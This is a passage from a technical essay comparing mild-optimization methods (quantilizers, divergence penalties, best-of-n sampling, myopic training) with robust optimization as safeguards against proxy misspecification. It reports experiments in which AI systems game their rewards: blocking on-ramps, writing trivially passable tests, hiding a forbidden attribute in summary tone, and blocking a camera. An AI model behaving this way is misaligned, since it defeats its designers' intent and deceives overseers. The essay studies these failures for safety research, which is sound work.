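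*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the proxy, since fast cars normally mean that traffic is flowing well. But the system that maximized average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while drivers on the ramps did not move.

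Human drivers hardly ever block a ramp, so a system that stayed close to normal driving would probably not have blocked one. Most methods of mild optimization rely on this idea, letting the system improve on some ordinary behaviour only to a limited extent.

### Optimizing within verified bounds

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a different safeguard. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and may produce a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone inadequate, and note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation.

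Inside such bounds, a system could in principle optimize without further limits, but the guarantee depends on the quality of the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it is hard to write a specification that closely matches what is meant. They suggest using several specifications at once and a cautious world model. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a score to designing the constraints. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions.

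Strong optimization makes these gaps more dangerous. It searches every option the bounds allow and picks the one with the highest score, which may have passed the check only because of an error in the model. The nominal antenna met every constraint in its model but still failed because its design magnified tiny errors. This is the argument for also limiting optimization within the bounds.

### Quantilizers and the bound on harm

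Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution of actions. The base might be the actions a human would take, weighted by their likelihood. A system can approximate a quantilizer with q = 1% by drawing 1,000 actions from the base and picking at random from the ten with the highest proxy scores.

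The bound on harm has a short proof. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops the actions outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm from action a, which may be unknown but is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

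Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the harm is. Suppose one in 10,000 of the loads an ordinary loader might choose would damage the vehicle in a way the listed item values do not reflect. With q = 1%, a quantilizer picks such a load at most 1% of the time. A maximizer picks a harmful load every time if that load has the highest listed value.

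No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. To see why, suppose only one action is harmful. The guarantee then limits that action's probability to D(a)/q, and since any action might be the harmful one, the same limit applies to all of them. A quantilizer achieves the highest score under these limits by giving the best actions as much probability as allowed.

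MIRI's *New paper* (2015) warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated decisions and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If the harm depends on a whole sequence of choices, the guarantee's factor of 2 at q = 50% compounds, so ten decisions allow up to 1,024 times the base's harm. If ordinary actions are often very harmful, a bound set at a multiple of that harm still permits a great deal of it.

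### A quantilizer in the loading example

Suppose the base distribution is a random choice of 100 of the 200 items. The value of such a load averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 2.05. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so a quantilizer with q = 1% averages about 55.5, or 26% less than the nominal optimum of 75.

Now suppose the base is a skilled loader who never takes the 80 least valuable items and picks 100 of the other 120 at random. These loads average 70, with a standard deviation of about 0.71.

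| Base distribution | Base average | Top 10% | Top 1% | Loss at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any 100 of the 200 items | 50.0 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 26% |
| Any 100 of the best 120 items | 70.0 | 71.2 | 71.9 | 4% |

The loss depends much more on the base than on q. With the random base, even a quantilizer that picks from the top one-millionth of loads gets only about 60, while its bound allows a million times the base's harm. With the skilled base, the quantilizer loses 4%. The load that is safe against every 10% weight error loses 6.3%, but the quantilizer's load has no protection against heavy items.

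### Satisficing, limited sampling and penalties

Satisficing means accepting any action whose score reaches a set threshold. A loader who accepts any load worth at least 70 never loses more than 6.7% of the nominal value. But satisficing does not limit harm, because it doesn't specify which acceptable action the system takes. MIRI notes that a satisficing system might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

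Best-of-n sampling draws n actions from the base and takes the one with the highest score. Language model developers often use it to choose among n answers to the same question. Like a quantilizer, it limits average harm, because the chosen action cannot do more harm than all n actions combined, and their combined harm is on average n times that of a single draw from the base. With the random base in the loading example, the best of 100 loads is worth about 55.1 on average, slightly less than the quantilizer's 55.5 under the same limit of 100 times the base's average harm.

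A penalty instead subtracts points for departing from a base policy, the system's rule for choosing actions before optimization. If the optimized policy π chooses an action with probability π(a) and the base policy with probability π₀(a), two common measures of the distance between them are

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) under π
- chi-squared divergence: the average of π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 under π

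Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare actions far more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose the base policy takes a disastrous action once in a million times. The optimized policy could take that action 10% of the time with a KL divergence of about 1, but about 0.1% of the time with a chi-squared divergence of 1.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on what a system can gain within a given KL divergence K. If rewards under the base policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average reward can rise by at most

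σ√(2K).

In the loading example, raising the random base's average value from 50 to 70.2, the value of the fully protected load, would require a K of at least 48. A quantilizer has a K of log(1/q), so q would have to be about 10⁻²¹, which would make the bound on harm too loose to be useful.

Early stopping limits optimization by ending training before the model has moved far from the base model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a KL penalty had no measurable advantage over early stopping. They trained language models on a proxy score and evaluated them with a separate "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. As the models moved away from the base model, the gold score first rose, then fell. At a given distance, models trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but not measurably higher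 gold scores.

### Penalties in traffic, pandemic and insulin control

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, with human play as the base. The quantilizers achieved higher true scores than full optimization in all three. But in two, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players, so the remaining optimization lowered the true score in those two cases.

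Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in more realistic simulators. Besides the traffic system, they trained one that sets pandemic lockdown rules and one that gives insulin to diabetic patients. The lockdown proxy leaves out the political cost, and the insulin proxy weights savings on insulin above health. The table gives the true cost of each policy, so lower is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands, in each simulator's own units.

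| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | 2.28 | 12.26 | 72.6 |
| Proxy, no limit | 57.38 | 29.57 | 599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | 1.33 | 12.20 | 73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on states and actions | 1.15 | 11.17 | 47.6 |
| Trained on the true objective | 0.93 | 2.65 | 43.4 |

Compared with unlimited optimization of the proxy, the chi-squared penalty cut the true cost by 98% in traffic, 62% in the pandemic and 92% in insulin control. The true cost was still higher than with training on the true objective, by 24% in traffic and 10% in insulin control, and it was over four times as high in the pandemic. Part of this remaining gap comes from the proxy rather than from weaker optimization, because a proxy that leaves out political costs gives the system no information about them, however hard it optimizes.

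The KL penalty did not help with insulin because it compared only actions. If a policy gives slightly less insulin each time, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but over many steps it can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared penalty in the table also compares the states the system reaches, such as glucose levels.

In a test on a language model, where a larger reward model supplied the true score, both penalties gave small gains over the base policy. The base policy scored 16.37, compared with 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. Optimizing without a limit lowered the score to 9.16.

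These figures are the best case for each type of penalty, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest true score, which a designer could not measure in practice. Their theory does suggest a strength for the chi-squared penalty. The weight on the square root of the divergence should be √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, which the designer still has to estimate. That weight is 0.44 standard deviations for r = 0.9 and 0.95 for r = 0.3.

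Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained policies in the same simulators against the worst true reward with a given correlation r to the proxy, which leads to a similar penalty. They chose r by the worst-case result, without using the true score. Their policies had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true scores. They also found that the earlier policies sometimes entered states that the base policy never visited. The penalty should have prevented this, but the network that estimated the divergence had not been trained enough.

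### How many answers a language model should sample

If the proxy is wrong mainly about the highest-scoring answers, a small n avoids most of the damage. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested this with 60,000 answers that Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, gave to one prompt. They made the proxy correct except on the top 5% of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. With n = 14, the highest-scoring answer falls in that top 5% about half the time, and with n = 50, 92% of the time.

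Their remedy, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n answers at random, favouring those with higher scores. When n was about 50 or more and the preference for high scores was set to its best strength, this raised the average true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also proved that under common conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so a designer can search for the best n directly. The search needs some true scores, for example from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use.

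Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on reasoning questions with known answers. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, and used a reward model to choose one. They also tried subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

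| Test | Plain, best n | Plain, n = 512 | With penalty, best n | With penalty, n = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

In this setting, stopping at the best n instead of continuing to 512 raised accuracy by 3 to almost 16 percentage points. The penalty improved accuracy further because it removed bad answers without discarding all the high-scoring ones. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

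A limit can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier sampling method, based on chi-squared divergence, as overly conservative. The method kept accuracy from falling as n grew, but it rarely did better than ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

The right limit also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. Aouad and colleagues trained proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model that supplied the true score. They then sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest true reward rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%. According to their theory, K should grow with log M, so in best-of-n sampling n can grow roughly in proportion to M.

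### Training without regard to later rewards

Myopic training limits how far ahead a system optimizes, but not how hard it optimizes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which each action earns only its immediate reward, plus a bonus if an overseer expects the action to be useful later. The system gains nothing by setting up a trick that would increase its reward in a later step.

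In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were so easy that bad code could pass. Myopic training lowered the measured reward but produced code that did better on held-out, high-quality tests. Because the model was already good at programming, Farquhar and colleagues had prompted it to write incorrect solutions at the start, which makes the size of the effect hard to generalize.

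In another test, the same model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but in the artificial data nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries and scored higher than it could have by following the rule. With myopic training, it scored about as high as it could without using nationality. Myopic training therefore reduced the measured reward by about as much as the model had gained by breaking the rule.

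Myopic training can also rule out good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. The team judged that the AI systems of early 2025 did not need myopic training because they could do only limited harm.

The performance lost by weakening optimization also depends on how accurate the overseer's advice is. In a small grid world, a program had to push one block into a hole, but it could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in a second block. With accurate advice, the fully myopic program did the task as intended. As the advice became less accurate, the program had to optimize further ahead to succeed at all, and if it optimized too far ahead, it blocked the camera.

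## Whether robustness costs predict the cost of weakened AI optimization

Some methods of weakening AI optimization are forms of robust optimization. A system penalized for departing from a base policy behaves exactly as if it were optimizing for the worst case within a certain set of errors in its reward, so the score it gives up is a price of robustness. But that set is very different from the uncertainty sets used for power grids or delivery routes, which limits how well the prices measured there can predict the score an AI system would give up.

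### A penalty as a worst-case change of reward

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version of this. For any convex penalty, the penalized policy is also an optimal policy for a different reward. An imaginary opponent chooses that reward to make the best achievable result as low as possible, but is penalized for moving away from the original reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which reward changes a KL penalty protects against.

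Suppose a system chooses among three actions with proxy rewards r(a) of 1, 2 and 3, and the base policy π₀ takes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The system chooses its probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ π(a)r(a) − τ KL(π, π₀),

where τ is the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each base probability by exp(r(a)/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The opponent may lower each reward by an amount d(a), which can be negative, as long as

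Σ π₀(a) exp(d(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

The most it can take from a policy π is exactly the penalty. Because the logarithm is concave,

Σ π(a)d(a)/τ − KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) log[π₀(a) exp(d(a)/τ)/π(a)] ≤ log Σ π₀(a) exp(d(a)/τ) ≤ 0.

The opponent reaches this limit with d(a) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which lowers the reward of every action the policy takes more often than the base does. The numbers below use τ = 1.

| Action | Base probability | Proxy reward | Penalized probability | Reward after the worst change |
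| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 1 | 18% | 2.03 |
| B | 30% | 2 | 29% | 2.03 |
| C | 20% | 3 | 53% | 2.03 |

The opponent makes all three actions equally good, so the system cannot do better by switching. The next table shows why the penalized policy is the robust plan for this set.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Lowest average in the set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | 1.70 | 1.70 |
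| Always C | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Penalized policy | 2.35 | 2.03 |

The price of robustness is 22%, the drop from 3.00 to 2.35.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a similar result for systems that earn a bonus for varied behaviour. A simulated robot trained with the bonus learned to push a puck to a goal by many routes, and some still worked after they added an obstacle. A robot trained without the bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. Their uncertainty set left out the base policy, which led to the odd conclusion that a larger bonus might reduce robustness to errors in the reward. Brekelmans and colleagues showed that including the base policy removes this conclusion.

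The set that a KL penalty covers would be a strange choice for a designer. The opponent can lower one reward only by raising another, so the set excludes the case where the proxy overrates C but is right about A and B. Suppose C's true reward is 5 lower than the proxy's. The base policy then earns 0.70 on average, the penalized policy −0.30 and a policy of always choosing C −2. The penalty limits the damage, but the system would have done better by keeping the base policy. A larger τ would help, but choosing it requires some idea of how wrong the proxy can be.

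*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses one coefficient to control how far the policy may move from the base and another, β, to control how much uncertain rewards are marked down. If the uncertainty about an answer's reward is normal with standard deviation s, the markdown is s²/(2β). With β = 1, an answer with an estimated reward of 3 counts as 2.5 if s is 1, but only as 1 if s is 2. A KL penalty ignores this difference, so it treats two equally unusual answers alike even if the designer has good evidence about one of them.

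### The quantilizer as a robust plan

The quantilizer's bound on harm is also a worst-case statement. Carey splits the true reward into the proxy and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part lowers the average reward under the base distribution by at most k. If the hidden part can only be harmful, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy score minus k/q, and some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy.

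In the loading example, suppose hidden harm reduces the value of random loads by 0.01 units on average. The guarantee is then 53.5 at q = 10%, 54.5 at 1% and 46.9 at 0.1%. The designer can therefore choose q much as a planner chooses Γ, if someone can estimate k.

The guarantee fails if hidden benefits can be as large as hidden harms. A rare disastrous action and a rare wonderful one could then cancel in the base's average, and a quantilizer might keep the disastrous action and drop the wonderful one. Carey shows that only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case. If instead the harm from any single action is capped but hidden benefits are unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or pure imitation, rather than anything in between.

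### Searching fully and stopping short

A robust optimizer still looks for the best plan, but for a changed problem. In the loading example, protection with Γ = 33.9 removes 3.4 units of capacity, and the optimizer finds the best load for the capacity that remains, losing 2.3%. A quantilizer has the full capacity but picks from the top 1% of random loads, and it loses 26%.

The robust loss is roughly the buffer times its shadow price, while the quantilizer's loss depends on q and on how far the base distribution falls short of the optimum, so one loss can rise while the other falls. Suppose the vehicle and the number of items are both 100 times as large.

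| Items | Robust plan, at most 1% risk of overloading | Quantilizer, random base, q = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2.3% | 26% |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 33% |

With more items, the weight errors cancel out more fully, so the buffer shrinks relative to the load. The values of random loads also cluster more tightly around their average, so even the top 1% are hardly better than the rest. A planner who used the price of robustness to forecast the loss from weakened optimization would underestimate it by a factor of 11 in the small problem and about 150 in the large one.

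The best reply is that nobody would use random loads as a base. With the skilled loader as the base, the quantilizer loses only 4% in the small problem and about 6% in the large one. AI developers also usually start from a model that is already capable. This is a good reason to expect a modest loss, but it depends on the quality of the base, which robustness studies don't measure.

A designer could also quantilize the large load in 100 separate blocks of 200 items, which would bring the loss with the random base back to 26%. If harm adds up across blocks, the total is still at most 100 times the base's harm. But if harm depends on how the blocks combine, the factor compounds across blocks, as it does over repeated decisions.

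### Harms that the model omits

An uncertainty set covers numbers that the planner has named, such as weights, demands or wind speeds, in a model the planner otherwise trusts. People also worry that AI systems will cause harms that nobody put in the model. Suppose one item, worth 0.7, contaminates everything packed with it and makes the load worthless. This isn't on the list of items, but experienced loaders have learned to leave the item behind. Suppose also that the depot turns away overloaded vehicles. The table shows each load's actual value.

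| Load | Everything as listed | All items 10% too heavy | One item contaminates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully robust | 70.2 | 70.2 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, skilled base | 71.9 | 0 | 71.9 |
| Quantilizer, skilled base of 90 items | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

The robust optimizer takes the contaminating item every time, because the item looks valuable and nothing in the uncertainty set counts against it. Protecting an optimizer against one kind of error does not stop it from exploiting another. The quantilizer avoids the item only because its base avoids it. If the base consisted of random loads, about 57% of the quantilizer's loads would contain the item.

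Guarding against both named errors and omitted harms lowers the listed value by 13%, compared with 6.3% for the robust load alone. The price of robustness therefore underestimates the loss from guarding against both.

Structural engineering provides the strongest counterexample. A safety factor also covers mistakes that no one has modelled, and the one in the two-part machine had a price of robustness of 50%. Such figures may be a better guide to the cost of weakening AI optimization than the 1% or 2% from power grids and linear programs. But an engineer knows to add strength, while the designer of an AI system may not know which quantity needs the margin.

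### Recovering value by planning ahead

Many of the lowest robustness prices depend on recourse. The distillation column's price fell from 39% to 5% when the operator could adjust it, and affine rules gave a feasible solution to a factory problem that had no feasible fixed plan. Both cases took more optimization than a fixed plan, because a computer worked out in advance how to respond to each outcome. A myopic or heavily penalized system may give up much of that value. If it does, the prices with recourse are too low as a forecast, and the prices of fixed plans may be closer.

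However, a mild system can inherit good responses from its base. Shopkeepers order more after a busy month, so a system that stays close to their behaviour will too. It will miss only the responses that the people it imitates have not discovered. Human overseers who can correct the system after each step also provide a kind of recourse, if they notice the problem in time.

### Two different yardsticks

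A planner can usually trust the nominal objective. A longer route uses more fuel, so a 5% price of robustness is a real loss if the forecast is right. An AI system's proxy score is in doubt, so part of the lost score may never have been worth anything. In the traffic simulator, a penalty that greatly lowered the proxy score cut the true cost by 98%. Robustness prices may therefore overestimate how much true performance is lost when an AI system's optimization is weakened. The antenna is the closest parallel, because its price of over 250% was measured against a design that nobody could build.

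But the lost score is sometimes real. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained systems on imperfect proxies in thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so finding the best policy is a linear program. As optimization strengthens, the policy moves towards a corner of the feasible set, and a slightly different proxy can lead to a different corner.

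In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. In the rest, it never fell below an earlier peak, so weaker optimization could not have improved it and would often have lowered it. The researchers drew the rewards at random, so the percentage could be very different for proxies that people design or learn from data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, determining when it is safe to optimize a proxy is one of the field's most important open problems.

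### The small average loss from a wrong objective

A result from operations research seems to make mild optimization unnecessary. Gancarova and Todd (2018), in *A Robust Robust Optimization Result*, asked how much a planner loses by maximizing a slightly wrong linear objective. Let the true objective be w·x and the nominal one v·x, where w and v are vectors at an angle α. The scaled loss is the shortfall in true value divided by the range between the best and worst feasible plans. If the true objective is equally likely to point in any direction and the error is random too, then for any closed and bounded feasible set the average loss divided by the average range is

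(1 − cos α)/2.

This is 0.8% for an angle of 10°, 6.7% for 30° and 25% for 60°.

The proof splits the true objective into two parts, w = v cos α + z sin α, where z is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The planner chooses x using only v, so z·x averages to zero, and the plan's average true value is cos α times its nominal value. By symmetry, the best true value has the same average as the best nominal value, M, so the average loss is (1 − cos α)M. The worst true value averages −M, so the average range is 2M. Dividing loss by range in each case and then averaging would be a more natural measure than dividing the average loss by the average range, but the two were close in tests on two NETLIB problems.

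By the same argument, any method that chooses a plan from the proxy alone earns a true score that averages cos α times its proxy score. Mild optimization that gives up 26% of the proxy score therefore also gives up, on average, 26% of the true score that full optimization would have earned. If errors were random in this sense, full optimization would be best on average however inaccurate the proxy, as long as α stayed below 90°.

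The loss can be far larger than the average. Gancarova and Todd also give a worst-case bound for feasible sets that fit inside a ball of radius 1 and contain a ball of radius r around the same centre. With r = 0.2 and an angle of 10°, the loss can reach 60% of the range, about 80 times the average. This happens when many plans tie on the nominal objective but differ greatly in true value. If the feasible set is a line along which the nominal objective does not change, the planner can lose the entire range. Near-ties kept the cost of protection low in the power grid, but they can also let a small error in the objective cause a large loss.

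The assumption of random errors is also doubtful for AI systems. A learned proxy tends to be least accurate where it had no training data, and strong optimization can lead the system there. Liu and colleagues show that if a policy visits situations that the base policy never reaches, the correlation between proxy and true reward does not limit how low the true reward can be.

Losing even a small share of the range between the best and worst outcomes can be unacceptable. If the best outcome is worth 100 and the worst is worth −10,000, then 0.8% of the range is about 80 units, most of what the system could have gained. The theorem is good evidence that a planner doesn't need exact weights in an ordinary objective, but it provides little evidence about a system that might find the one plan for which those weights are disastrously wrong.

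### A direct measurement

The closest existing experiment is in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026), which compares robust training with ordinary training. It trained a language model with half a billion parameters on a proxy reward model and measured the results with a hidden "gold" score from a larger reward model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs of answers. The table gives the highest gold score during training, as an improvement over the starting model.

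| Training method | Peak gold score |
| --- | --- |
| PPO, a standard method | 1.20 |
| GRPO, another standard method | 1.27 |
| Robust to the worst value | 0.79 |
| Robust to the worst regret | 1.43 |

The standard methods' peak scores are what early stopping could achieve with perfect timing. One robust method scored 38% lower than GRPO's peak and the other scored 13% higher, although both were designed to handle errors in the same proxy.

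For example, suppose three answers have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 1, and an opponent can change the scores by 2 points in total. The policy with the best worst-case value splits its choices evenly between the top two answers, because the opponent does the most damage by lowering the score of whichever answer the policy picks most often. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret picks the top answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. Only changes that would make another answer better count towards its regret, so it follows the proxy's ranking more closely and does better if that ranking is right.

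Wang and colleagues argue that a KL limit is a last resort, because the system still maximizes the same wrong score over a smaller set of policies. They prefer to correct the score. But their correction also depends on the size of the error, and they used the gold model to estimate it and to tune other settings, which a designer who lacks the true objective could not do.

A more direct test would solve one planning problem with nominal, robust and mild optimization, and score all the plans on a true objective that the planners never see. One team would write that objective for a realistic problem, such as loading vehicles or scheduling power stations. A second team would receive only a proxy, error ranges for the data and a record of past human plans, which would serve as the base distribution for mild optimization.

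The second team would submit nominal plans, robust plans for several values of Γ, quantilizers for several values of q, penalized policies and combinations of these. It would have to fix every setting before seeing any true scores. The first team would also score the human plans and the best plan for the true objective, to show how much improvement was possible.

The test should vary errors in the listed data separately from harms missing from the proxy, because each method handles only some of these errors and harms. It should compare methods both at equal loss of proxy score and at equal rates of serious failure. Comparing methods at equal cost can make one look far better than comparing them at equal safety does, as the structural designs showed. The results should include averages, the worst 1% of outcomes, and the number of problems with no feasible plan.

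The teams would need dozens of problems, with different amounts of spare capacity and human planners of different skill. For each problem, they would record the price of robustness and the true performance lost through mild optimization. If the two are correlated across problems, the published prices have some predictive value even though the two differ in size. The loading example suggests that they will not be correlated, and that the gap between the human plans and the nominal optimum will predict the loss better.
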